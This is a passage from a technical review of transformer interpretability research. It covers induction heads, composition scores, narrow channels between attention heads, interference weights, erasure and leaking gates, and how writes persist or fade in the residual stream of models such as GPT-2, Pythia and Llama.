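Some do, and the best-studied case is the induction head described earlier. Suppose a text contains the name "Vera Lund" and later "Vera" again, with each word being one token. An early head has added information about "Vera" to the stream at "Lund". At the second "Vera", the induction head finds this information through its keys, attends to "Lund" and raises the logit for that word.

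Elhage and colleagues tested this account on a two-layer model. They gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so that knowledge of language could not help, and the induction heads still attended to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token. They also multiplied the weights along the path from a token, through the first head, to the induction head's key. The resulting matrix had almost entirely positive eigenvalues, as expected if it matches each token with itself.

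They found the cooperating heads with the composition score, which compares the size of the virtual weights with the sizes of the two matrices behind them:

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}.$$

Here $W$ is the writer's matrix, $R$ is the reader's, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For K-composition, $W$ is the earlier head's $W_O W_V$ and $R$ is the later head's $W_Q^\top W_K$. For two neurons, the score is the absolute cosine of the angle between the earlier neuron's write direction and the later neuron's read direction. In the earlier four-dimensional example, the score is 1 from A to the first neuron, 0.45 from B to the first neuron and 0 from B to the second. Random directions in four dimensions typically give 0.5, so B's link to the first neuron is no stronger than chance.

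In the published diagram of the two-layer model, the only substantial scores were for K-composition, and they all involved a single first-layer head. Elhage and colleagues later corrected this diagram. Their software had changed the order of the matrices in the product to save time, which is harmless for eigenvalues but not for $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

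The original diagram accidentally showed how much the induction head builds its query from the same subspace that the earlier head writes to. An induction head needs this overlap, so the diagram showed the induction circuit clearly and hid most other links. The corrected diagram still has the strong link from the previous-token head, but it also shows two of the induction heads reading from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The claim that the model contained almost no other composition was therefore wrong.

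### Channels one or two dimensions wide

The composition score is less informative in larger models. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) applied it to the heads that complete the Mary-and-John sentences in GPT-2 small. Pairs of heads that path patching had already shown to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

An identity that Wang proves helps to explain this. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of parts that each read along one direction and write along one direction. If $p_k$ is the $k$-th part's share of the reader's squared size, $q_l$ the $l$-th part's share of the writer's, and $\theta_{kl}$ the angle between what one reads and the other writes, then

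$$C^2 = \sum_{k,l} p_k\,q_l\cos^2\theta_{kl}.$$

A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such parts, so the score averages over 4,096 pairs of directions. If all parts are equally strong and one pair lines up perfectly, that pair adds only 1/4,096, or 0.00024, to $C^2$. Random orientation gives an average $C^2$ of 1/768, or 0.0013. A narrow channel can therefore be masked by the other differences between trained heads.

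Merullo and colleagues scored each part of the writer separately, which in this example would raise the aligned part's $C^2$ to 1/64, twelve times chance. This made the known links stand out. One part of head 8.6 (head 6 in layer 8) scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's parts when paired with name mover 9.9. The other S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name, also had one or two dominant parts. Head 3.0, which detects repeated tokens, reaches the S-inhibition heads' values mainly through two parts.

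To test whether these parts matter, Merullo and colleagues deleted them from the weights one at a time and measured how much more attention the name mover paid to "Mary" than to the first "John". Deleting a head's highest-scoring part generally reduced this difference by 7–14%, although deleting that of head 7.3 on its own had little effect. When they kept only the highest-scoring part of each S-inhibition head, the difference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3. It fell to 0.04 when they instead kept the part each head writes most strongly, so alignment with the reader was a much better guide to which parts matter than write strength.

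They then replaced the output of head 8.10 with a multiple of the single vector that its high-scoring part writes. Changing the multiple in one direction made the name mover attend less to the first name in the sentence, and changing it in the other direction made it attend less to the second, regardless of which name was correct. Random heads and other parts did not have this effect. The vector seems to encode whether to attend less to the first or second name, with no information about what the names are.

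In a further test, exchanging only these one-dimensional signals between sentences that differed in the order of the names reduced the model's preference for the right name by 97.5% on average, but the model switched to the other name in only 35% of cases. So although the signals seem to be almost the whole mechanism when judged by the average reduction, something else often still determines which name the model prefers.

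A channel this narrow can carry only so much information. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a shopping list, then the same list in a different order with one item missing, and had it supply the missing item. By adjusting the signal along three directions, they could make the name mover attend to any chosen item on a short list. Different regions of this three-dimensional space corresponded to different positions in the list, but this arrangement began to break down at around nine or ten items. When the researchers set the signal to the region for the correct item, accuracy on three-item lists rose from 64% to 86%. With eight items it reached about 51%, roughly the unaltered model's accuracy with four. Because they used the right answer to choose the signal, these figures measure what the channel can carry, not what the model could achieve by itself.

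The method found no such narrow channel for the induction circuit, where no single part of previous-token head 4.11 stood out in its link to induction head 5.5. A likely reason is that the induction circuit's message is larger. Identifying the preceding token among 50,257 possibilities takes many dimensions, whereas one number is enough to specify which of two names to avoid.

*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Gabriel Franco and Mark Crovella, 2025) later looked for signals in particular texts. It used the singular vectors of $W_Q^\top W_K$ to isolate low-dimensional signals that earlier components wrote and that cause a head to attend to a given token. The method can trace a circuit for one prompt from a single run of the model. It comes closer to showing what the model transmits than a score computed from weights does, but it covers only signals that affect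 attention patterns.

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), Yiwei Wu, Atticus Geiger and Raphaël Millière trained a transformer on short programs that assign numbers to variables or set one variable equal to another. To give a variable's value, the model had to follow a chain of up to four assignments and ignore irrelevant ones. It began by guessing numbers at random, then learned a shortcut that favoured early assignments, and finally learned to follow the chain. By changing the model's internal values, they found that it used the residual stream as addressable memory, with attention heads moving information between positions. This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce this kind of memory, though the model was trained only on this task.

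### A map of every possible link

Wang computed the composition score, which Wang calls the "coupling coefficient", for every possible pair of writer and reader in seven models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-2 small has about 633 million pairs, which fall into 18 classes such as head to head, neuron to head and embedding to neuron.

The classes can be compared because $C^2$ has the same chance level, $1/d$, for all of them. Wang also derived the variance for heads, so we can measure how many standard deviations a pair of heads is from chance. The table gives the share of pairs at least two standard deviations above or below chance.

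| Model | Through keys: above / below | Through queries: above / below | Through values: above / below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small, untrained | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% |
| GPT-2 small, trained | 55% / 34% | 61% / 27% | 25% / 65% |
| Pythia-160m, after 1,000 steps | 61% / 0% | 73% / 0% | 15% / 7% |
| Pythia-160m, fully trained | 50% / 27% | 65% / 16% | 21% / 63% |
| Pythia-6.9B, fully trained | 84% / 4% | 50% / 10% | 31% / 50% |

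Averaged over the three kinds of input, 70–89% of the head pairs in each trained model were far from chance. The pairs below chance are more surprising, because their writes are closer to perpendicular to what the later head reads than random directions would be. Training therefore seems to reduce interference between many heads. In Pythia, most of this separation appeared only after the first thousand training steps, by which time many pairs were already above chance. Wang leaves open why the separation is most common for values.

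(Pythia rotates each query and key by an amount that depends on the token's position. Merullo and colleagues regarded this as an obstacle to scoring such models, since the plain product $W_Q^\top W_K$ leaves the rotation out. The value figures don't have this problem.)

A score above chance is weak evidence that two particular heads communicate. In trained GPT-2 small, nearly half of all pairs score that high, and heads can share directions simply because almost all of them read the token embeddings. Wang therefore also compared each pair with other trained pairs of the same kind and the same distance apart. Only 1,051 of 28,512 possible links between heads stood out. These links connect 6.4% of the head pairs in neighbouring layers and 11.8% of those eight layers apart. This fits the prediction that distant components have direct links, though weights alone can provide only limited evidence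 for it.

For each of GPT-2 small's five induction heads, head 4.11 had the highest whole-matrix score of any head that could write to the induction head's keys. Merullo and colleagues found no outstanding part in this link, but a whole-matrix score can detect a link even when no part stands out. Suppose all 64 directions that one head writes match the 64 that another reads, with equal strength. Then $C^2$ for the whole matrix is 1/64, twelve times chance, and each part also gives 1/64. Scoring whole matrices is therefore better for finding broad channels, and scoring parts for finding narrow ones.

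In GPT-2 small, 78,861 neuron pairs have a cosine of at least 0.23, compared with 0.07 pairs expected by chance, and 2,066 of them have a cosine of at least 0.5. On ordinary text, the activity of these 2,066 had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This would be expected if the first neuron drives the second, but the two could also be active together because both respond to something earlier.

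### What happens when the linked heads stop sending

Wang used an algorithm to divide the network of links between heads in GPT-2 small into communities, and one community of 30 heads contained all five induction heads. To test this community, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The model's average loss was 12.61 nats on the first half and 0.21 on the second, and the difference measures how much copying lowers the loss.

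Wang then froze heads by replacing each head's output, before multiplication by $W_O$, with its average. A frozen head still adds a constant vector to the stream, but that vector carries no information about the text.

| Frozen heads in GPT-2 small | Share of copying gain lost | Rise in loss on ordinary text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1.9% | 0.03 nats |
| The five induction heads | 60.8% | 0.09 nats |
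| The other 24 heads in the community | 13.5% | 0.21 nats |
| Those 24 heads and 4.11 | 72.9% | 0.31 nats |
| The whole community | 94.7% | 0.51 nats |

Freezing 30 random heads with the same distribution over layers typically removed 1.9% of the gain. The community therefore contains the heads needed for copying, even though Wang chose its members using only the weights.

The first row shows that a strong link is not always a necessary one. Head 4.11 has the strongest links to the induction heads' keys, but freezing it alone hardly affects copying. Freezing it together with the other 24 heads has a far larger effect than the two separate results suggest, so some of those heads can probably compensate for it.

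The experiment also tests heads rather than links, so the 94.7% result doesn't establish that the information travels along the links on the map. Path patching would be needed to test that.

The communities are less distinct in some other models. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contained 443 of 1,024 heads, and freezing it removed 97.1% of the gain. A random set of the same size from outside the community removed only 2.9%. But a set matched by layer had to include 222 of the community's heads and removed 90.5%. In GPT-Neo, random sets removed 64–97%, and Wang doesn't count that model as evidence.

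### Two directions that many heads share

Wang also looked for directions that many heads use at once, by adding up how strongly each direction couples to every head's matrices, the embeddings and the unembedding. Of the ten strongest, Wang chose the two that carry the most information about a token's position compared with information about its identity. Induction depends on position, so these two seemed likely to be important for copying. The Pythia models have no position embedding matrix, so Wang estimated their position information from the stream itself.

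Deleting these two directions from the stream before every layer and before the unembedding removed 82–96% of the copying gain in six models. The table compares this with deleting the two directions along which the middle of the stream varies most. Choosing directions by variance is a standard way to find important ones. Each cell gives the share of the copying gain lost and the rise in loss on ordinary text, in nats.

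| Model | Wang's two directions | Two directions of greatest variation | Two random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 92.3%, +1.6 | 87.4%, +7.0 | 0.2%, +0.1 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5%, +3.4 | 88.5%, +7.7 | 1.3%, +0.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8%, +1.3 | 86.6%, +3.4 | 0.1%, +0.0 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8%, +8.1 | 42.0%, +3.8 | 3.0%, +0.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9%, +9.7 | 78.0%, +7.2 | 0.2%, +0.0 |
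| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5%, +8.6 | 84.5%, +8.2 | 0.2%, +0.0 |

Because loss on ordinary text also rose, the result is much less specific than it looks from the copying figures alone. An increase of 8 nats makes the correct token about 3,000 times less likely, so the Pythia models could hardly predict anything after the deletion, and their failure to copy is weak evidence about induction in particular. The evidence is better for GPT-2 small and large, which were less damaged, although the correct token still became about four or five times less likely.

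Wang points out that in the GPT-2 models, the loss on the first half of the copying test rose by at most 1.1 nats. But the tokens there are random, and the intact model's loss on them is already higher than uniform guessing would give, so that loss can't reveal much damage to ordinary prediction. The experiment shows that many components depend on these directions, but it doesn't identify a message from one component to another.

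Wang says the map shows "potential connectivity, not traffic". A high score means the later component would respond if the earlier one wrote along the shared directions. It does not show that this happens on real text or that it helps.

### Large weights that do nothing useful

Some of the largest virtual weights in a trained model make its predictions worse. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found an example in a one-layer transformer with a stream width of 256 and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, described in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", predicting "E" after "IN". But on the direct path from the current token to the prediction, the largest virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions". Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, any effect this weight has on the prediction is harmful.

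Such a weight can exist because the stream is narrow. The direct path has $4{,}096^2$ weights, or about 16.8 million, but it passes through only 256 dimensions, so its matrix has rank at most 256 and about 2 million independent parameters. Training therefore can't set each weight separately, and improving useful weights can leave others large by accident.

To examine the rest of the model, Turner and colleagues replaced the MLP's neurons with 4,096 learned features that are easier to interpret, and wrote out all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and predictions. The original model's 2.9 million parameters became about 331 million virtual weights. They estimated each weight's effectiveness, meaning how much it changes the predictions. For samples of weights, they also measured helpfulness, meaning how much the loss rises when the weight is removed.

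The size of a weight was a poor guide to either quantity. Among the direct weights from "IN", the median size was about a third of the largest, but the median effectiveness was 10,000 times smaller than the largest. Across the whole model, removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Removing the smallest weights first raised the loss far more. Almost all of the most effective weights were helpful, while those of middling effectiveness were a mix of helpful and harmful.

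The largest weights can also mislead when contributions from two paths cancel. One feature in this model responds to line breaks in computer code, yet its largest positive direct weights came from token positions. The attention path carried almost exactly the opposite position information, so the sum of the two was roughly constant. The direct path alone would have wrongly suggested that the feature detects position.

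Some large weights did help, such as those of a feature for Chinese text, whose largest weights were on Chinese punctuation and on the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Nearly half of the sampled weights had a positive average helpfulness, so the results do not mean that only a few weights matter.

Turner and colleagues studied links between tokens, features and predictions, not between pairs of heads, and their model has only one layer, so their percentages don't apply to Wang's map. But virtual weights between heads pass through the same kind of narrow stream, so some of the strong links on the map may be accidents too. The weight from "IN" to "utions" has a causal effect that does not help the network, so it is interference by the standard for signals in an earlier section.

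### How many sources a component depends on

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) started from particular predictions instead of the full set of weights. Oskin mainly used a newly trained model with GPT-2 small's architecture, and counted each neuron and each of the 64 dimensions of each head's output as a component, 46,080 in total.

The components' positive and negative contributions to the predicted token's logit largely cancel. The negative ones typically add up to 20 times the net total in magnitude. Adding contributions from largest to smallest, a median of 53 components reach 90% of the net total. If signs are ignored, the median number needed to reach 90% of the absolute total is 23,971. The figure of 53 is partly a result of the counting method, because a few large positive contributions can reach a small net total while thousands of others remain to cancel.

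However, experiments support the idea that a few components matter most. Removing the 128 largest contributors changed nearly every prediction, while removing 128 random components changed at most 5%. Oskin also found small sets of components that could produce the predicted token with every other component at that position set to zero. The median set had 8 components, and no random set of 8 produced the predicted token in any of 115 predictions.

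These small sets are not unique. In a comparison of searches from two different starting points, a fifth of the pairs of sets had no component in common. The search also left all other token positions intact, so eight components can't produce a prediction without the rest of the network.

The same pattern appears in the input to a single neuron. About a dozen earlier components account for 90% of the net input, compared with many thousands if one ignores the signs. Removing a neuron's main sources reduced its activation by two thirds, while removing the same number of random earlier components left it unchanged. This is better evidence of reading than a large virtual weight, because it comes from the model's activity on real text. But removing a source also changes what the components in between write, so the test doesn't isolate direct links.

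Oskin also tested whether the other components store information for later tokens, in which case removing them should harm the predictions at later positions. Oskin kept only the components that carry a prediction and removed everything else at that position, then repeated the test keeping an equally large random set instead. The damage to predictions over the next 16 to 512 tokens was about the same in both cases, and Oskin concluded that the remaining components do not mainly serve later tokens. The comparison doesn't seem to settle the matter, because both versions remove more than 99% of the components at the position, so any information stored there for later tokens would be lost either way.

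A large part of each layer's output was a fixed linear function of its input. Oskin fitted one matrix per layer to predict the stream after the layer from the stream before it, then tested it on new text. The prediction accounted for 74% of the length of what the layer added, or about 55% of its squared length. A pure rotation of the stream accounted for 63% of the length. When Oskin replaced one layer with its fitted matrix, the top prediction stayed the same in a median of 92% of cases, although this may be partly because any single layer matters little.

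This result only partly fits the channel description. Applying the same linear map to every text only rearranges information already in the stream. Much of what the layers write would then maintain the stream, and only the rest would be messages that depend on a particular computation.

### Channels built on purpose

*The Transformer Cookbook* describes hand-built networks, including a head that fetches the content of the previous position and a complete induction head. The recipe for the previous position assumes attention that selects only the highest-scoring positions, whereas trained models use softmax, which gives every position some weight. These constructions prove that an additive stream can carry such messages, but not that training finds the same solution, because all the write and read directions were chosen by hand to fit.

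Researchers can change a trained model's behaviour by adding a vector, called a steering vector, to the stream. If the behaviour changes as intended, then later components respond to that vector's direction, but the model may never write in that direction on its own. Merullo and colleagues reduced this uncertainty by taking their vectors from the weights of particular heads, so a real component does write in the direction they tested.

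Even so, the effects can be hard to predict. Merullo and colleagues noticed from the weights that one part of head 8.3 is strongly linked to name mover 9.9. Head 8.3 seems to attend to words that could plausibly continue the text. On web text, adding a large negative multiple of that part's write direction slightly increased the name mover's attention to those words on average, but the result varied between examples.

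Oskin built an attention head and a neuron into a trained model. The head marks the occurrence of a chosen token, and the neuron, two layers later, reads the mark. With both in place, an edit to the model took effect only where the token had occurred earlier in the text. According to Oskin, the model uses only about a quarter of the stream's width, and the same quarter at every depth. A random direction could therefore carry the mark without any other component being set up to read it.

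Oskin's experiment shows that a message can pass through a working model's stream without getting lost among the other information there. Oskin designed the writer and the reader to match. It remains open whether components that train together use such free directions and, if most of the width is free, why they leave it unused.

How well a write keeps its direction depends on where it enters the residual stream. A write before the second layer kept only a tenth of its direction by the time it reached the unembedding, while one in the last third of the network kept up to eight tenths, except in the last layer, where preservation fell again. Later components may have re-encoded the information from early writes along other directions, so the loss of direction doesn't necessarily mean that the information is gone.

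Oskin also installed a new association in a single spare neuron, calculating the neuron's read and write directions from the model's existing weights. The target token rose from rank 578 to rank 1, and the loss on other text increased by 0.25%. An established editing method, which adds a rank-one matrix to a whole weight matrix, increased that loss 40 times as much just to bring the target into the top ten.

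In another experiment, Oskin used an artificial writer to drive a neuron two layers later that the model had learned in training, and 86% of the effect passed through that neuron. Some response was certain, because adding a signal along a neuron's read direction changes its input. But the signal could have been lost in the layer between, or more of the effect could have gone through other components. The experiment shows that a trained neuron can receive a signal aimed at it from two layers earlier, but not which of the model's own components normally send it one.

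## Does what a layer writes stay in the stream?

What a layer writes always remains a term in the stream's sum. Elhage and colleagues claim that it persists until another layer deletes it, which also implies that later layers can still read it. Later layers may be unable to read it if another component adds the opposite vector, if later writes grow so large that normalisation shrinks the old one to almost nothing, or if the layers in between move the information to other directions.

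In the four-dimensional example, A writes (0, 2, 0, 0) and the first neuron reads along (0, 1, 0, 0). A later write of (0, −2, 0, 0) cancels A's signal. A later write of (0, 0, 0, 20) leaves the signal in place, but RMSNorm then reduces A's contribution to the first neuron's input from 1.39 to 0.20. A later write of (0, −2, 0, 2) moves the signal to the fourth coordinate, which the first neuron can't read, though another neuron could.

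### Components that oppose what they read

Like neurons that write the negative of what they read, an attention head can remove a direction from the stream. If the head attends only to its own position and $W_O W_V\,v = -v$, it adds $-v$ whenever the stream contains $v$ there. The heads that Elhage and colleagues suspected of deleting information attended mostly to the current token, and their $W_O W_V$ matrices had large negative eigenvalues.

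Most recent models use gated neurons, which read the stream along two directions and write

$$g(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x)\,w_{\text{out}} .$$

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared each neuron's $w_{\text{in}}$ with its $w_{\text{out}}$ in 12 models of up to 9 billion parameters. They distinguish enrichment neurons, which add more of the direction they read, from depletion neurons, which subtract it. In all 12 models, the median cosine between the two vectors was positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the late depletion neurons sharpen the prediction. If so, their function would not be to free space in the stream.

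Copy suppression is a clear example of removal that helps the prediction. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and colleagues described an attention head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit, which keeps the model from repeating words too confidently.

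### Six heads that erase the output of one

The best worked case of deletion comes from Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*. They studied GELU-4L, a four-layer model with a stream width of 512, and measured how much of a write $b$ is present in a vector $a$ by the projection ratio

$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}.$$

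The ratio is 1 if the write is fully present and 0 if nothing is left along its direction. The ratio for L0H2, a head in the first layer, rose to about 1 when the head wrote and stayed there until the end of the second layer. It fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads.

Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2. Together they typically removed 91% of its output, but they removed less than 70% in a quarter of cases and more than 113% in another quarter.

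To test whether these heads were responding to L0H2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from the input to the heads' value matrices and left the rest of the stream unchanged. This raised the projection ratio after the layer from 0.12 to 0.91, so the heads read L0H2's output and add its negative to the stream. The ratio fell again in later layers of the altered run, which suggests that components there remove some of what the six heads leave behind.

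Janiak and colleagues define erasure as the removal of information that other components have already used. Their experiments show that L0H2 writes an output and that the six heads remove it, but they don't identify a component that uses it in between. It is therefore hard to say whether the six heads clear memory that the model has finished with or correct an output that it never needed.

### Credit for a write that is gone

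Erasure can make direct logit attribution, which credits a head with its write multiplied by the unembedding matrix, overstate the head's effect on the output. Suppose a head's write raises one word's logit by 2 and later heads that remove the write lower it by 1.8. Direct attribution credits the first head with 2 and the later heads with −1.8. Removing the first head would lower the logit by only 0.2, because the later heads would then have nothing to cancel.

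Something similar happens in GELU-4L. Janiak and colleagues compared L0H2's apparent effect on the gap between the model's top two predictions with the part of the six later heads' effect that depends on L0H2. The correlation was −0.70, and on average the later heads cancelled 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution.

They also wrote prompts to expose the error. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model correctly prefers "bottom" to "top", and direct attribution assigns part of this preference to L0H2. But L0H2's measured contribution stayed the same when its input was replaced with unrelated text, across 300 random texts. The other high-scoring heads lost much of their measured contribution in the same test. L0H2's contribution therefore doesn't depend on the prompt's content. It resembles the constants in an earlier section that can be moved between heads without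 changing the model. This also weakens the case for memory management, because what the six heads remove seems, at least along these directions, to be much the same whatever the text.

Direct attribution is also biased towards late layers. In Oskin's GPT-2-sized model, it assigned about twice as much credit to the later half of the network as to the earlier half. Yet removing the top 16 components from the later half changed 32% of predictions, and removing the top 16 from the earlier half changed 29%. A component that affects the output only through later components gets no credit. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers and checking the results with activation patching.

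### Gates that leak

In larger models, a good deal of cancellation happens between neighbouring layers. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) starts from a 2025 result by Patrawala and colleagues, who found that in five of seven model families the writes of adjacent layers point partly against each other, with an average cosine of about −0.2. They suggested that each layer adds candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones.

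Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested this by removing the previous layer's write $v$ from the input of the next MLP. What the next layer writes along $v$, as a fraction of the length of $v$, then splits into three parts:

$$\frac{\hat v\cdot c_{\text{next}}}{\lVert v\rVert} = T + C - D .$$

Here $T$ comes from attention, $C$ is what the MLP writes along $v$ even when $v$ is missing from its input, and $D$, the damping, is how much less the MLP writes along $v$ because $v$ is present. In five models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the damping exceeded $T$ and $C$ combined, so the next layer removed a net 14–24% of the previous write. In four others it removed a net 1–5%. GPT-2's layers also damp the previous write, but they add more along it than they remove.

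Most of the damping in gated models came from neurons whose gates were closed. The usual gate function, SiLU, is slightly negative for negative inputs. If a neuron writes along the same direction it reads, and it reads a value of 1, it adds 1.76 along that direction when its gate input is 2 and subtracts 0.27 when its gate input is −1. At any token 62–83% of gates were closed, so these small subtractions add up. A neuron that looks like an enrichment neuron from its weights can therefore remove some of what it reads at most tokens.

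This removal isn't specific to what the previous layer wrote. In all ten gated models, the MLP damped the same layer's write from a different token more strongly than the actual write. It also reduced random directions by an average of 15–46%, although it amplified between a fifth and a third of them. To confirm the cause, Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of its gate function. The cosine between adjacent writes went from −0.18 to +0.02, and loss rose by 0.165 nats. With the same training and an unchanged gate function, the cosine stayed at −0.17.

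Defenders of the channel description can reply that a shared memory needs deletion. Components write in far more dimensions than the stream has, so old messages would soon fill it if nothing were removed. This reply works well for cases like L0H2, where the removal depends on a particular write, but less well for leaking gates, which weaken information whether or not the model still needs it. If ten MLPs in a row each removed 20% of what was left of a write and nothing restored it, only about 11% would remain.

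A memory can still work even if it leaks. The memory chips in ordinary computers lose their charge within a fraction of a second, so a circuit keeps rewriting their contents. Neurons with open gates could do the same for some directions, since Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that such neurons amplify their read direction when they write along it. Training might also place long-lived messages in directions that the MLPs don't shrink. Neither possibility has much direct evidence yet. Over the training of OLMo-1B, the damping grew from almost nothing to 0.30 while the other two parts hardly changed, so the leak comes from training as well as from the gate function.

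### Old writes shrink as the stream grows

A write can also fade even if no later layer cancels it. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured the length of the stream vector in GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers. The vector grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, so it was 4.9 times as long by layer 41. Because each component reads a normalised copy of the stream, a write from layer 5 is only about a fifth of its original size when layer 41 reads it, even if every later write is perpendicular to it. At this rate, a write loses half its size about every 16 layers.

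The stream vector also tends to get longer with depth in other models, though at different rates. In GPT-2 small, its length grew faster than exponentially, but in some EleutherAI models it shrank over part of the depth. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues also found that average length increased with depth in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024). In the 12-layer models in Oskin's *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), the stream grew by a factor of 1.59 over layers 1 to 6 and 1.74 over layers 8 to 11.

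Heimersheim and Turner traced part of the growth to the weights. In GPT2-XL, the attention heads' $W_O W_V$ matrices grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs. The MLPs were harder to explain, because none of their weight matrices grew at the expected rate, although a rising share of their neurons became active when given random inputs.

Heimersheim and Turner favour the explanation that overshadowing old information is easier than cancelling it, though they present this as a guess. To cancel a vector $v$, a component has to write exactly $-v$, but it reads only the normalised stream, which doesn't preserve $v$'s actual length. Writing something 4.5% larger avoids the problem. The first token fits this explanation because it can't attend to any other token, so its vector is nearly the same in every text and the model could learn the right amount to subtract. The models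 whose streams get shorter are evidence against a strong version of the idea, as is GELU-4L, where six heads cancel most of a write despite normalisation. But those heads cancel it imprecisely enough to be consistent with the difficulty that Heimersheim and Turner describe.

How much dilution matters depends on the reader. It shrinks all old writes by the same factor, so they keep their proportions to one another, and a reader whose direction is perpendicular to the newer writes could make up the loss with larger weights. Readers don't seem to do this in general, since Heimersheim and Turner cite measurements in which the query, key and MLP read matrices stay about the same size at every depth. If the read direction isn't perpendicular to the newer writes, larger weights don't help, because they amplify the interference too. (Dilution is one of the reasons for the redesigned streams that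 a later section describes.)

### Coordinates that change with depth

The tuned lens was early evidence that layers don't keep information in fixed directions. For each layer $\ell$ it learns a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$, and then decodes the corrected vector with the model's own final steps:

$$z_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}\big((I + A_\ell)\,x^{(\ell)} + b_\ell\big).$$

Training adjusts the correction to bring the decoded prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. With $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ at zero, this is the logit lens, so the correction shows how far the layer's coordinates differ from those of the output. But the correction may also do more than translate between coordinates, because a trained map can use any pattern in the stream that predicts the next token, including patterns that no later layer uses.

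Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained such lenses for eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the two largest, the lens ranked the model's final prediction first at about 20% of positions after layer 1, while the logit lens did so at almost no positions until near the end of the network. Lombardo and colleagues also compared the directions that the lens corrects most strongly between neighbouring layers. These directions changed fastest in roughly the first and last fifths of the network and were most stable in the 59% between them.

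Oskin found a similar mismatch when reading the weights of single neurons. Oskin tried to predict, from a neuron's read direction, which eight of 512 common tokens activate it most. Comparing the read direction with the unembedding identified 7% of the right tokens, against 1.6% by chance. Comparing it with the average vectors that the same tokens produce at the neuron's own layer identified 59%. So a token's identity lies along different directions at different depths, and neurons respond to the directions used at their own layer.

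### One dictionary for every layer

Lawson and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for persistence. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called latents, and rebuilds each stream vector from a few of them. Researchers usually train one per layer, which makes it hard to tell whether a latent in layer 3 is the same as one in layer 9. Lawson and colleagues instead trained a single autoencoder on the vectors from all layers of a model and allowed it 32 latents per vector. If writes persist in place, a latent should switch on at some layer and stay on in later layers.

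For a given token, most latents were active at only one layer, but that layer could differ between tokens. The variance of the layer at which a latent was active was only about 1–10% as large for a single token as over many tokens. Applying a tuned lens to the vectors first, so that all layers use more similar coordinates, made latents active at slightly more layers but didn't change the overall result.

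This seems to count against persistence, particularly because whole stream vectors were fairly similar from one layer to the next, and more so in larger models. But dilution alone could also make a latent switch off. The autoencoders keep only the 32 strongest latents per vector, so an old feature drops out once 32 others are stronger, even if it is still present and readable. Substituting the autoencoders' reconstructions for the stream vectors also raised the loss by 0.35 to 1.48 nats, which shows that they missed some of what the model uses.

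### How many directions survive

The share of features that keep their direction depends on the kind of feature and the distance between layers. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) followed 17 concepts in 29 models and compared each concept's direction at the layer where it starts to form with its direction once it has settled. In 15.4% of the 493 cases, the cosine between the two directions was below 0.1, meaning almost nothing of the original direction was left. The other 84.6% did not necessarily keep their direction, since that group would include a case with a cosine of only 0.3.

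Features that represent one particular token are more stable than features that respond to several things. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), the similarity between the first two layers was 10.7 standard deviations above chance for single-token features and 4.0 for the others. Writes from late layers also pass through fewer layers before the output, which is consistent with Oskin's finding that a tenth of a write's direction survives from the bottom of the network and up to eight tenths from the last third.

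Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) report results more favourable to persistence in *Transformer Dynamics*. In Llama 3.1 8B, the value of a single stream coordinate after one sublayer had a correlation of more than 0.8 with its value after the next, even in early layers, and the correlation rose with depth. But small changes accumulate over the 63 steps from the first sublayer to the last. If the changes were independent, a correlation of 0.99 per step would give a correlation of 0.53 between the first and last values, and 0.9 per step would give almost zero.

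### A rotation that later layers could expect

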